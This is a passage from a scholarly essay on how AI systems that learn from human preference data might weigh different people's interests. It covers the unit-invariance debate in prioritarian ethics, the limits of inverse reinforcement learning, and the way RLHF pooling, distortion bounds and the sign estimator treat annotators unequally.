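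The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had reached the same rule in 1975 from a different axiom, that society should prefer a change if at least half the people prefer it and nobody prefers the opposite. Argenziano and Gilboa object that this would let society take a cent from one person, who doesn't notice, and give it to another, who does. They think such a scheme feels like deception. Ng replies that their own rule would approve the same transfer if we ignore its side effects.

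Counting noticeable steps gives sensible answers in many everyday cases. A disabled driver notices every hundred metres between the car and the shop, while other drivers might not, so the disabled driver should get the nearest space. Someone who is starving notices an extra ten cents, but someone who already spends $500 a day would hardly notice another dollar. The rule therefore supports progressive taxation without any prioritarian formula.

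It also gives more weight to people who make finer distinctions. Argenziano and Gilboa describe a connoisseur and a novice who must share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. The connoisseur perceives many more steps between the bottles, perhaps because years of wealth have trained their palate, and so gets the better one. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that we should count steps over a lifetime. Giving the novice some of the good wine now may teach them to appreciate it, so that both people can enjoy it later.

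This reply helps only novices who can learn. Someone who could never acquire the taste would still get the ordinary bottle, which is reasonable for wine but less so for other goods. Suppose depression has dulled Ann's responses to almost everything, so she perceives few differences between her options. The rule would give her interests less weight because of her illness, whereas a prioritarian would probably think she needed more help. A defender of the rule can answer that Ann really would gain less from most goods, and that a cure would restore many noticeable steps and so deserves high priority. But if there is no cure, the rule still gives her interests less weight.

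Edgeworth accepted such conclusions and went further, arguing that people with a greater capacity for pleasure should receive more resources and that this capacity rises with evolution. He made an exception for famine, when he thought people should get equal shares regardless of capacity because privation is so painful. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) presents these unequal capacities as part of his attempt to make utilitarianism an exact science based on psychophysics and evolutionary biology. A modern defender can reject his views about evolution and still count noticeable steps equally, but must accept that some people will receive more resources because they feel more.

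Ng thinks giving extra priority to the worse off would be a mistake on this scale. The poor already get more weight because a dollar brings them more noticeable steps, so applying a concave function to the steps would be "double discounting". His argument is persuasive if our sympathy for the worse off is about income. Prioritarians say it is about well-being, and would give Ann's noticeable step more weight than Ben's if her life were going worse.

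Noticeable steps alone cannot show who is worse off. Argenziano and Gilboa stress that their method compares only differences in utility, and that misery need not mean the same thing for different people. The method therefore supports the utilitarian sum but no rule that gives priority to the worse off. Engineers may already be using a similar unit, because in the Bradley–Terry model a 75 per cent chance of choosing one response over another corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1 for everyone.

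## Whether a moral ranking must be unchanged by a change of units

Much of the case against applying a prioritarian formula to learned utilities rests on one test. When we added 20 to everyone's numbers, the sum of square roots switched from favoring Y to favoring X. The new numbers were as good a common scale as the old ones, so the rule's ranking seemed meaningless. But we applied the same formula, √w, to both sets of numbers. If we had changed it to √(w − 20) when we added the 20, Y would still have beaten X by 4 to 3. The objection therefore depends on whether prioritarians may adjust the formula in this way.

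### The case for a fixed formula

Matthew Adler treats it as a fundamental principle that a change of units must not change a moral ranking. Nebel compares someone who breaks this principle to a runner who is willing to run a certain distance when it is given in miles but not when it is given in kilometres.

Adler argues that if two measures agree on everyone's levels, gains and ratios, but a formula ranks outcomes differently under each, then the formula must depend on something else in the numbers. The only other thing in them is an arbitrary choice of scale. The title of *Utils and Shmutils* refers to two units of well-being. If outcome X were better in utils and outcome Y were better in shmutils, we would have to know which unit was correct before we could choose between them, but neither unit is correct.

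This is persuasive when both sets of numbers describe the same lives. But Amartya Sen noticed in 1977 that the formal condition also applies when the lives themselves differ. Everyone's numbers may double because we halved the unit or because everyone is better off. Similarly, the figures (20, 29) for X and (24, 24) for Y could describe Ann's and Ben's original lives measured from a lower zero, or lives that are 20 units better.

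A prioritarian who uses the square root on the original scale wants to treat these cases differently. If only the zero point of the scale has moved, Y is still better. If everyone is really 20 units better off, Ann is no longer so badly off that her gain of 4 justifies Ben's loss of 5, and X is better. A rule that uses only the numbers cannot give both answers, because the numbers are the same in both cases.

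### The scale as an input

In *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, Morreau and Weymark (2016) propose that a welfare rule should take the scale as an input alongside the numbers. On their account, a scale includes an interpretation that fixes what each number means.

They illustrate this with a rule that sets a minimum acceptable level of well-being. If everyone reaches the minimum in both options, the rule favours the option with the higher total. Otherwise it favours the option whose worst-off person is better off. The table applies the rule to two options, P and Q.

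| Situation | P | Q | Minimum | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lives, original unit | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 25 | P |
| Everyone half as well off, original unit | (20, 35) | (25, 25) | 25 | Q |
| Everyone half as well off, unit halved | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 50 | Q |

The top and bottom rows contain the same numbers for P and Q but opposite verdicts. This violates the standard framework, which requires the same ranking whenever the numbers are the same. Yet the rule behind the verdicts is easy to understand. If well-being were simply life expectancy, the minimum would be 25 years in both rows, written as 50 half-years in the bottom one.

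Morreau and Weymark keep a weaker form of invariance, which requires the ranking of outcomes to stay the same when only the scale changes. The ranking of number lists chosen for one scale therefore determines the ranking for every other scale, but invariance no longer restricts that first choice. This undermines the proof that ranking by the sum is the only option when each person has a separate zero. The proof assumes that the same ranking of number lists applies before and after a zero moves. If the scale is an input, moving a zero changes the scale, so a different ranking can apply to the shifted numbers.

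Even Arrow's conclusion no longer follows. When utilities are purely ordinal and cannot be compared between people, the rule for the original scale can still take account of more than one person. Morreau and Weymark explain that the interpretation of the numbers adds information that people's preferences do not contain. This is a legitimate way to avoid Arrow's conclusion, but someone has to provide the interpretation.

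### Constants with units

Nebel objects that this approach replaces one moral rule with a separate rule for each scale. He prefers a single formula in which well-being keeps its unit, as quantities do in physics. The law that force equals mass times acceleration relates quantities such as 5 kilograms, not bare numbers like 5. Many laws also contain constants with units, such as the gravitational constant, whose units are force times length squared divided by mass squared. Switching from metres to feet changes the constant's numerical value but not the force we calculate with it.

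In Nebel's example, trees start at 1 metre and double in height every year. One gardener grows a tree for one year and another for two, so their average height is 3 metres. A rival grows two trees for 21 months each, and their average is about 3.4 metres. If every tree grew for twelve times as long, the first gardener's trees would have the higher average. This reversal does not show that the year is the only correct unit of time, because the formula for a tree's height, 2^(t/1 year) metres, gives the same height whether we write t in months or years.

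The exponential prioritarian rule, which adds up −e^(−cw), works the same way. An exponent must be a plain number, so if w is an amount of well-being, c must be a number per unit of well-being. When we divided everyone's numbers by 10, we kept c at 0.1 and the ranking switched from Y to X. But 0.1 per old unit is 1 per new unit, since the new unit is ten times as large. With c = 1, both options get their original scores and Y comes first again.

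This matters most for people with negative well-being, because the isoelastic family fails below zero and Campbell Brown's result seemed to rule out every other prioritarian rule. Brown's proof assumed that if a loss of 0.8 offsets a gain of 1, a loss of 1.6 must offset a gain of 2. On Nebel's view, doubling these numbers doubles what people actually gain and lose rather than changing the unit, so prioritarians can reject the assumption. They can then use the exponential rule for both good and bad lives without believing that well-being has a natural unit.

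Some egalitarian views also benefit if a moral ranking can change with the units, because they hold that inequality grows when everyone's well-being rises by the same percentage. Nebel cites Serge-Christophe Kolm's account of the settlement that ended the French strikes of May 1968. Labourers on 80 pounds a month got 10 more and executives on 800 got 100 more. Both raises were 12.5%, but the radicals felt cheated. They may have been wrong about inequality, but they weren't mistaking a real raise for a change of units.

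Nebel accepts that an extra constant makes a theory less simple, and that we may have no independent reason to believe in it. He thinks an attractive moral rule can still justify one, as the law of gravitation justifies its constant. The analogy is weaker for c, because physicists can measure the gravitational constant. No experiment can measure c, so the evidence for it would have to come from moral judgments. Someone who thinks that, starting from equality, one person's loss of 2 units exactly offsets another's gain of 4 must set c at about 0.24 per unit. People who accept different trades will get different constants.

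### Ranking lives without numbers

Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, goes further and removes numbers from the description of well-being. How good a life is for someone is not a number, just as their height is not a number. If both were numbers, it would make sense to ask whether someone's life is better than they are tall. The moral rule ranks distributions of these degrees of goodness, which Nebel calls values, instead of distributions of numbers.

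The constant in the exponential rule is then an amount of well-being, λ, equal to 1/c. The rule divides each person's well-being by λ, which gives a number that is the same in every unit. For Ann and Ben, Y is better if λ is less than about 20 of the original units, and X is better if λ is more than that.

We can rewrite the square-root rule in a similar way by measuring from a particular life. Let L be the number for Ann's life in X, and add up the square roots of w − L. L is 0 on the original scale and 20 after we add 20 to everyone's numbers, so Y ranks higher by 4 to 3 both times. If we then double all the numbers, L becomes 40, X becomes (40, 58) and Y becomes (48, 48). Y still ranks higher, by 5.66 to 4.24, which is the same ratio as before.

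This rule is strictly concave above L and gives the same ranking under every change of a common scale. We showed earlier that no prioritarian sum could do this, but that derivation kept g fixed when the numbers changed, and here g changes with them. The rule still fails for anyone whose life is worse than L, so a prioritarian who used it would have to choose a life much worse than Ann's as L.

Nebel argues that a moral rule can give importance to a particular life even if the structure of well-being doesn't mark that life as special. The Mohs scale, for example, only puts minerals in order of hardness, and a collector who wants only rocks above a certain hardness still treats it as just an ordering. This is a reply to the possible objection that a special level adds information that a common scale doesn't contain.

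Someone could still defend invariance as a claim about real changes, which Nebel calls Automorphism Invariance. Suppose we can compare levels and gains but nothing else. If everyone became better off by the same amount in every option, all those comparisons would stay the same, so the claim implies that the ranking of the options must too.

One argument for this is that we can tell how well off people are only by comparing them with other people or other outcomes, so we could never detect a uniform rise. If the correct ranking depended on such a rise, we could not know that ranking. Nebel answers that many rankings would be the same either way, such as those where one option is better for everyone. He adds that if we are confident that Y is better than X, that is some evidence about how well off Ann and Ben are.

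A bolder argument holds that a uniform rise would not be a change at all, just as some philosophers think that doubling every mass in the universe would change nothing. Nebel replies that we call such a doubling undetectable because we know the laws of physics. We are still arguing about the laws of ethics, so we cannot assume that they are unaffected by uniform changes.

These replies show that a prioritarian ranking can be meaningful without being invariant. If everyone could rise from misery to comfort, it would be strange to rule out in advance that this could affect how we should weigh their interests. But the worry about knowledge remains serious for engineers, because an AI system needs an actual figure for L or λ, even if a philosopher can accept that some moral truths are unknowable.

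### Finding the constant in learned utilities

We could write √(w − 20) because we had added the 20 ourselves. Nobody has a record of such shifts in utilities learned from two people's choices. To use L for both Ann and Ben, engineers would need to compare levels and find the number on Ben's scale that represents a life exactly as good as L. To use λ, they would need to compare gains and find how large λ is on each person's scale. Preferences between gambles provide neither comparison. Adler's reference lives would provide both, but only if we could judge that they are equally good for everyone.

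In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022), Nebel shows that a rule can avoid comparing people's utilities by using a separate constant for each person. He treats the weights in Harsanyi's theorem as constants with units. Ann's weight is an amount per unit of her utility, so doubling the numbers that represent her utility halves the number that represents her weight. On this reading, we can state and accept a weighted sum of utilities without claiming that Ann gains more or less than Ben.

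A square-root rule could also use a separate starting level for each person. If both levels are 0, Y wins by 4 to 3. If Ann's level is −16 and Ben's is 0, X wins by 7 to 6.47. Both rules are meaningful, but without a way to compare Ann's life with Ben's, we cannot choose between the rules on the basis of who is worse off. Nebel makes the same point about a rank-weighted rule built on separate levels. It looks egalitarian but isn't, because it ranks people only by how far each is above their own level. An engineer could use such a rule, but could not use it to favour the worse off.

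### Systems that are retrained

The approach does help when engineers retrain a system, because the learned utilities may come out with a different zero or unit each time. If the engineers leave the square-root formula unchanged, the system could switch from Y to X even though neither Ann nor Ben has changed.

To prevent this, the engineers could include the same two reference outcomes for each person in every round of training. Suppose Ann's reference outcomes had utilities of 0 and 10 in the old version and have 3 and 23 in the new one. Each new number is then twice the old one plus 3, so if Y now has a utility of 11 for Ann, that corresponds to 4 on her old scale. The engineers can do the same for Ben and then apply the original formula. They have to assume that each person's reference outcomes are as good for that person as they were before, but they don't have to compare the two people.

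That assumption can be false. Suppose that between the two rounds Ann develops a painful illness that makes every option worse for her by the same amount, including the reference outcomes. Her choices between gambles stay the same, so her converted utilities do too. A prioritarian would give her more weight because she is now worse off, but the system would give her the same weight as before.

The conversion also preserves any mistake in the original scale. If the first round of training had produced (20, 29) for X and (24, 24) for Y, the square-root formula would have chosen X, and the conversion would have kept that choice in every later round. Morreau and Weymark's weaker invariance allows either starting scale, so engineers who follow it can make a system consistent without learning whether Ann is worse off than Ben.

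## What choices reveal about the size of a person's utility

A system's starting scale comes partly from people's choices and partly from the assumptions engineers use to turn those choices into numbers. The scale depends heavily on those assumptions even when the system is learning about only one person.

### Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

Suppose a system watches only Ann and assumes that she acts perfectly by some reward function R. Researchers usually multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Replacing R with aR + b, where a is positive, multiplies every policy's total reward by a and adds b + γb + γ²b + …, or b/(1 − γ). The best policy is still the best, so Ann's choices don't reveal a or b. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this ambiguity unproblematic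 because rescaling leaves the preference ordering unchanged. That is right for a system that serves only Ann, but a system must know a and b to weigh her interests against Ben's.

Perfect behaviour leaves much more undetermined than a and b. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), describes the whole set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that a constant reward always fits, because it makes every action equally good. A function that gives a reward of 1 for whatever Ann does and 0 for everything else also fits.

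Ann's mistakes help to narrow the set. Cao and colleagues assume that she usually takes better actions but sometimes takes worse ones, and that a number λ measures how random she is. Her choice frequencies then show how much worse each action is than the others open to her in the same situation. They don't show how good it is for her to be in that situation. We can pick any number v(s) for the value of being in each situation s, and exactly one reward function will combine those values with her actual behaviour:

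f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next situation),

where π(a|s) is how often she takes action a in situation s. With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, f consists of 30 numbers. The frequencies in each situation add up to 100 per cent, so they supply only 20 independent numbers, and the 10 values of v remain free.

For example, suppose Ann is ill. Each day she can take a medicine that makes her well from the next day on, or do nothing and stay ill. The discount factor is 0.9, and the totals in the table assume that she takes the medicine at once.

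| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the medicine while ill | 0 | 20 |
| Doing nothing while ill | 0 | 2 |
| A day in good health | 10 | 10 |
| Total if she starts ill | 90 | 110 |
| Total if she starts well | 100 | 100 |

Under either function, putting off the medicine for a day lowers her total utility by 9, so she behaves the same way. But the first function gives her a lower total when she starts ill than when she starts healthy, and the second gives her a higher one, as if she enjoyed taking the medicine. A system that used the second function's totals to measure her well-being could give her priority when she is healthy and withdraw it when she falls ill.

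Researchers call the change from one function to the other potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the same ambiguity remains when situations and actions vary continuously, and that behaviour provides no information about rewards in situations that have no chance of arising. Software can still return a single reward function even though the data do not determine it. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), for example, uses a normalisation to select one function from all those that fit.

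Cao and colleagues prove that we can recover a person's reward function up to a constant if we observe them in sufficiently different environments, or acting with two different discount factors. If Ann's medicine stopped working, for instance, she would be indifferent to it under the first reward function but would keep taking it under the second. But the proof assumes that we know λ, and it doesn't determine the zero point.

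*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that people's behaviour reveals even less about their utility when they have reached a limit, such as a safety constraint. The same mathematics applies to a budget. If Ann spends every dollar she has, her spending is consistent with many different values for one more dollar, and a rule for helping the poor requires that value.

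Asking Ann to compare whole courses of action doesn't remove every ambiguity either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit such comparisons equally well, even with infinite data. They recommend judging a data source by whether the ambiguity it leaves matters for the task. By that standard, data good enough for planning Ann's day may be useless for deciding whether she is worse off than Ben.

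### Preferences and errors

So far Ann's only mistakes have been random slips. People also make systematic mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a system could learn both what someone wants and how they go wrong. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases.

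Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, which is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour anyway. If Ann walks home by the river every day, she may like the view and plan well, hate the view and reliably choose what she hates, or have no preferences and walk there out of habit. Watching her in more environments doesn't show which explanation is right, since each can be extended to cover whatever she does next.

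Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and by this measure some of the strangest explanations are among the simplest. A planner that always does what Ann did, with a reward of zero for everything, takes hardly more code than a description of her behaviour. The program also barely gets longer if we reverse the sign of any plausible reward function and have the planner minimise reward instead of maximising it, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether what looks like Ann's best outcome is really her worst.

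A plausible account of a person is probably longer than these degenerate ones, because it has to state the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people offered for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the plausible account is longer, but they do not prove it. Their results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since any explanation could have the shortest code in a contrived one.

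Nobody seriously believes that Ann hates everything she pursues. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and add that people often reach the same judgments about one another's preferences and mistakes. They conclude that people must share some beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour, and that these beliefs, which they call normative assumptions, did not come from observation alone. Engineers can build such assumptions into a system, but then some of what it learns about Ann will depend on them.

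The problem also arises in everyday cases. Suppose Ann is entitled to a housing benefit but never fills in the form. She may have little use for the money, or she may need it badly and find the form overwhelming. A system that treats her behaviour as nearly rational will infer that she has little to gain. If the people who struggle most with forms are also the worst off, this error will hide the needs that a prioritarian cares about most.

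### Consistency and strength of preference

Even if we set systematic errors aside, the amount of random error matters. The Bradley–Terry model in its general form says that someone picks x over y with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where β measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that β runs from zero, where choices are completely random, to infinity, where the person always picks the better option. The formula contains β only as a multiplier of the utility difference. Doubling β and halving all of a person's utilities leaves every probability unchanged, so data can reveal only the product.

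Suppose we ask Ann and Ben many times to choose between X and Y. Ann picks Y 73 per cent of the time, so her product is 1. Ben picks X 88 per cent of the time, so his is 2. Each row of the table fits these figures perfectly.

| Ann's β | Ben's β | Ann's gain from Y | Ben's loss from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

If both people answer equally reliably, Ben has twice as much at stake and a utilitarian chooses X. But if Ben is four times as reliable, Ann has twice as much at stake and the utilitarian chooses Y. If Ann answers less consistently because she is tired or reading in her second language, an engineer who gives everyone the same β will conclude that she cares less. Someone who wants noticeable differences to count equally could adopt a common β as a moral rule, but that rule would not measure how much Ann and Ben have to gain.

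If one person's answers are inconsistent, we can use how often they choose each option to estimate the relative sizes of their utility differences, without offering them any lotteries. Suppose Ann picks Y over X 73 per cent of the time and X over Z 88 per cent of the time. If a logistic curve turns utility differences into probabilities, the second gap is twice the first. But the ratio depends on the shape of the curve. With the logistic curve, a 99 per cent preference implies a gap 4.6 times as large as a 73 per cent preference does. With a curve based on the normal distribution, which many statisticians would find equally natural, the gap is 3.8 times as large. And if Ben picks X every time, no finite gap fits best, because a larger one always makes his record slightly more probable.

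### One reward model for many people

Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's pooled comparisons, and the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of this and trace its central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring chess tournaments.

Fix a prompt, and suppose each response y meets rivals z that come at random from the candidate responses. Write P(y, z) for the probability that a random annotator prefers y to z, and σ(t) for 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The Borda score B(y) is the average of P(y, z) over the rivals. Fitting the model means choosing rewards r that maximise the average of

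P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

If we raise r(y) slightly, this average changes in proportion to the average over z of P(y, z) − σ(r(y) − r(z)). At the maximum, that difference must be zero, which gives

B(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The model must correctly predict how often y beats a random response z, which is y's Borda score, B(y). Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z. Each term rises with t, so f does too, and f is the same function for every response. Since B(y) = f(r(y)), one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

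The example of Ann and Ben shows how little the sizes of their preferences affect such a fit. Suppose their utilities really are on a common scale and β is 1 for both. Ann, whose utility is 0 in X and 4 in Y, picks Y 98.2 per cent of the time. Ben, whose utility is 9 in X and 4 in Y, picks X 99.3 per cent of the time. If they supply equal numbers of comparisons, X wins 50.6 per cent of them and gets a reward 0.023 higher than Y's. If Ben's utility in X were 900 instead of 9, X's lead in reward would grow only to 0.036, although its advantage in average utility would grow from 0.5 to 446.

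Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe this effect as a weighting of annotators. They assume that each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution. The pooled fit then points in the direction of a weighted average of the annotators' feature weights. It gives each annotator more weight the less predictable their answers are. For a single comparison the relevant quantity is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of picking one of the responses. It is 0.25 for someone who could go either way and about 0.02 for someone who is 98 per cent sure. (Aouad and colleagues conclude that the fit ignores people with extremely strong preferences. Their formula implies something milder, which is that a person's influence stops growing once their preferences are strong enough.)

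A consistent annotator therefore seems to care more when engineers fit each person separately with a common β, but gets a smaller weight when they pool the data. Some developers discard even more information by recording only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win, so a 51 per cent majority counts as much as a 99 per cent one.

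### The same frequencies with different average utilities

An engineer who wants only the highest average utility cannot rely on pooled data alone, even with two responses and unlimited data. The table shows two populations that choose between responses y and z, with β at 1 for everyone. The split-population example adapts one from Aouad and colleagues.

| Population | Utility of y minus utility of z | How often y wins | Average difference |
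|---|---|---|---|
| Split | +1 for 70 per cent of people, −10 for 30 per cent | 51.2 per cent | −2.3 |
| United | +0.047 for everyone | 51.2 per cent | +0.047 |

In the split population, the majority picks y 73 per cent of the time and the minority almost never does, so y wins 0.7 × 0.731, or 51.2 per cent, of comparisons. The fitted reward is the same for both populations and ranks y first, which is right for the united population but wrong for the split one, where z has the higher average utility. If the minority's −10 were −1,000, y would still win 51.2 per cent of comparisons.

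This happens because the logistic curve flattens out, so each person in the minority moves the win rate by at most half a vote, however strong their preference. If the chance of picking y rose in a straight line with the utility difference, the average chance would depend only on the average difference, and win rates would show which response had the higher average utility. Halpern and colleagues state the general result that every nonlinear curve allows such pairs of populations.

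### Two for everyone, or three for some and one for others

Pooled data are even less useful for favouring the worse off. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the Nash product and every prioritarian sum are higher for the first response. Suppose each annotator compares y and z once in one of these three populations.

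| Population | Response y | Response z | How often y wins | Better for a prioritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 for everyone | 3 for half, 1 for half | 50 per cent | y |
| B | 2 for everyone | 2 for everyone | 50 per cent | neither |
| C | 3 for half, 1 for half | 2 for everyone | 50 per cent | z |

In populations A and C, half the people prefer y and the other half prefer z equally strongly, so their votes cancel out. In population B, nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random. The engineer sees a 50 per cent win rate in each case.

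If each annotator made the comparison twice, we could tell B from A and C. People in A and C would repeat their first answer about 61 per cent of the time, while people in B would repeat it only half the time. But no number of comparisons between y and z would separate A from C, because in both populations half the people gain 1 by moving from y to z and half lose 1. Choices depend only on differences in utility, so a gain from 2 to 3 looks the same as a gain from 1 to 2. To tell A from C, we would have to know whether the people who gain from the move are better or worse off to begin with. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to optimise any welfare function, but only under structural assumptions about people's utilities. Those assumptions must then supply the utility levels that the comparisons don't reveal.

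### How much average utility can be lost

If pooled choices can't guarantee the highest average utility, we can still ask how far below it a method might fall. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A method with a distortion of 1 would always achieve the highest average utility. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β.

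With one comparison per user and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

At β = 5, where a user with the strongest possible preference picks the better response 99.3 per cent of the time, this comes to about 2.5. A case based on the proof shows why. About 2.5 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from every other. Everyone else gets 0 from the special response and 0.01 from every other. The few strong preferences balance the many weak ones, so every pair of responses splits the votes evenly. The special response has an average utility of 0.025 and the others about 0.01, but the data don't show which response is special.

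The limit is roughly β/2 when β is large, so, surprisingly, it gets worse as people answer more reliably. Reliable people almost always pick the better response, which makes their answers nearly identical. Someone who picks it 99.9 per cent of the time may care a little more or a great deal more than someone who picks it 99 per cent of the time, and one answer from each will almost never show the difference.

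Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of responses that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other mixture. The Borda rule does worse, with a distortion of at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the limit above. That square is about 6.4 at β = 5.

RLHF can do far worse than this because of the penalty that keeps a language model close to the one it started from. Suppose β is 10 and there are three responses. One user in 5,000 gets a utility of 1 from response b and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets 1 from c, 0.1 from a and nothing from b. If nearly all the comparisons are with c, both a and b almost always lose. But b wins slightly more often, because the few users who like it almost always choose it over c, so b gets a higher reward than a. This would do no harm if the system could choose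 c. But if the starting model almost never produces c, the penalty may limit the system to a and b. RLHF then chooses b, whose average utility is 500 times lower than a's. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β in this way, whereas Nash learning keeps the same guarantee as before.

All these guarantees depend on comparisons between people that can't be made from the data alone. Putting everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 is a weaker assumption than zero–one scaling, because nobody's utilities have to reach either end. But distortion is a ratio of averages, so it still needs a common unit and a meaningful zero. If we added 1 to every utility in the example with the special response, nobody's choices would change, but the ratio between the two averages would fall from 2.5 to 1.015. Using the same β for everyone fixes the unit by assuming that people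 whose choices are equally consistent care equally. A low distortion also doesn't protect the worse off, since a policy can have a high average utility and leave some people with nothing.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues avoid the worst cases by also assuming that individual utilities are symmetric around the average, so that for every annotator who likes a response more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. Under this assumption, y wins more than half of its comparisons with z exactly when y has the higher average utility.

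Their sign estimator uses this fact. The usual procedure fits a utility function to the exact win rates, while the sign estimator selects one that agrees with as many individual choices as possible, regardless of the size of its predicted gaps. With symmetric preferences and unlimited data, it ranks responses by average utility. If utility is a weighted sum of features, it also recovers the relative sizes of the average weights, but not their overall scale.

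Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on simulated people modelled on real users, without requiring their preferences to be symmetric. The angle between the estimated weights and the true average weights, which would be zero for a perfect estimate, fell from 63 degrees with the standard method to 41 degrees with the sign estimator. Disagreement with the population's true average preferences fell from 12 to 8 per cent. This is a real improvement for a small change to the training procedure, though simulated people may be easier to learn about than real ones.

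The sign estimator assumes symmetry, which fails badly in the split population because a minority has much more at stake than the majority. Response y wins 51.2 per cent of the comparisons there, so the sign estimator, too, puts it first, despite its lower average.

The average it aims at also depends on two conventions: every annotator's choices are equally noisy, and one reference option has a utility of zero for everyone. If Ben answered more carelessly than others, his preferences would look weaker and count for less in the average. Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem in support of averaging, but the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person should get. And an ordering of averages contains no information about individuals, so a prioritarian can't use it to identify who is worse off.

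### Preferences and well-being

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences would be the wrong thing to measure even if engineers could measure the strength of everyone's preferences on one perfect scale. They say people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a utility function records the result without the reasons. They conclude that the sum of people's expressed preferences may not track their welfare.

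An annotator who follows instructions to mark the less harmful response is applying a standard, and may gain nothing personally from either response. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that developers often treat such judgments as if they showed what annotators prefer overall. Even a reward model that predicted these judgments perfectly would not measure how well any annotator's life was going.

Even on such a scale, a priority rule could favour the wrong person, as it can under zero–one scaling. Suppose Ravi is rich and healthy, but what he wants most is for a distant rainforest to survive, and loggers have cut it down. His utility on the perfect scale is 10. Ann sleeps rough but has modest wishes, and her utility is 30. The square-root rule gives a small gain to Ravi about 1.7 times the weight of the same gain to Ann. Ravi's preferences are further from being satisfied, as the scale correctly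 shows, but he is not worse off than Ann.

Adler's method would remove the rainforest from Ravi's score, because it uses only informed preferences about a person's own life. But the system would then need to know why people choose as they do, and Ravi's donation to the rainforest looks the same whether he gives for the forest's sake or because he hopes to retire there.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer AI systems to follow standards that suit the systems' roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. Their list of alternatives to adding up preferences includes prioritarian ways of drawing out people's moral judgments. Priority for the worse off would then be a principle that people endorsed rather than a curve that engineers applied to learned utilities. AI systems would follow it only if enough people endorsed it, and they would still have to find out who was badly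 off.

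## What evidence beyond choices could add

Engineers can collect more than one choice per annotator. They can ask several questions, time the answers, ask how many dollars an improvement is worth, or ask people how their lives are going. This evidence could fix a person's unit, so that we know how large each of her gains is, fix her zero, so that we know how far above it she is, or put everyone on a common scale. Doing one of these doesn't guarantee the others. If we learn that one of Ann's gains is twice as large as another, we still can't compare either with a gain of Ben's.

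### Two comparisons from each person

With one comparison per person, we cannot tell an indifferent population from an evenly split one. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) show how much a second comparison adds. They model a person's utility as a weighted sum of a response's features, such as detail and warmth of tone, and call the list of weights the person's type.

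Suppose half of one population loves detailed responses, the other half hates them, and nobody cares about warmth. In another population, half love warm responses, half hate them, and nobody cares about detail. We ask everyone whether they prefer a response that is more detailed and warmer than its rival, and then whether they prefer one that is more detailed but colder. Both populations split evenly on both questions. But each person in the first population gives the same answer twice, while each person in the second changes their answer, so an engineer who knows which answers came from the same person can tell the populations apart. This matters for inequality because a detailed response pleases half of the first population and displeases the other half, but leaves everyone in the second indifferent.

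Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the average type, provided the questions cover every possible combination of features. Write θ for a person's type and q for the feature differences in a randomly chosen question. If we average q over all questions, counting it as zero whenever the person says no, the result points in the direction of θ, because the questions are symmetric around it. Its length is a constant c that is the same for everyone. Averaging over people then gives

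average of q × (share who say yes to q) = c × (average θ).

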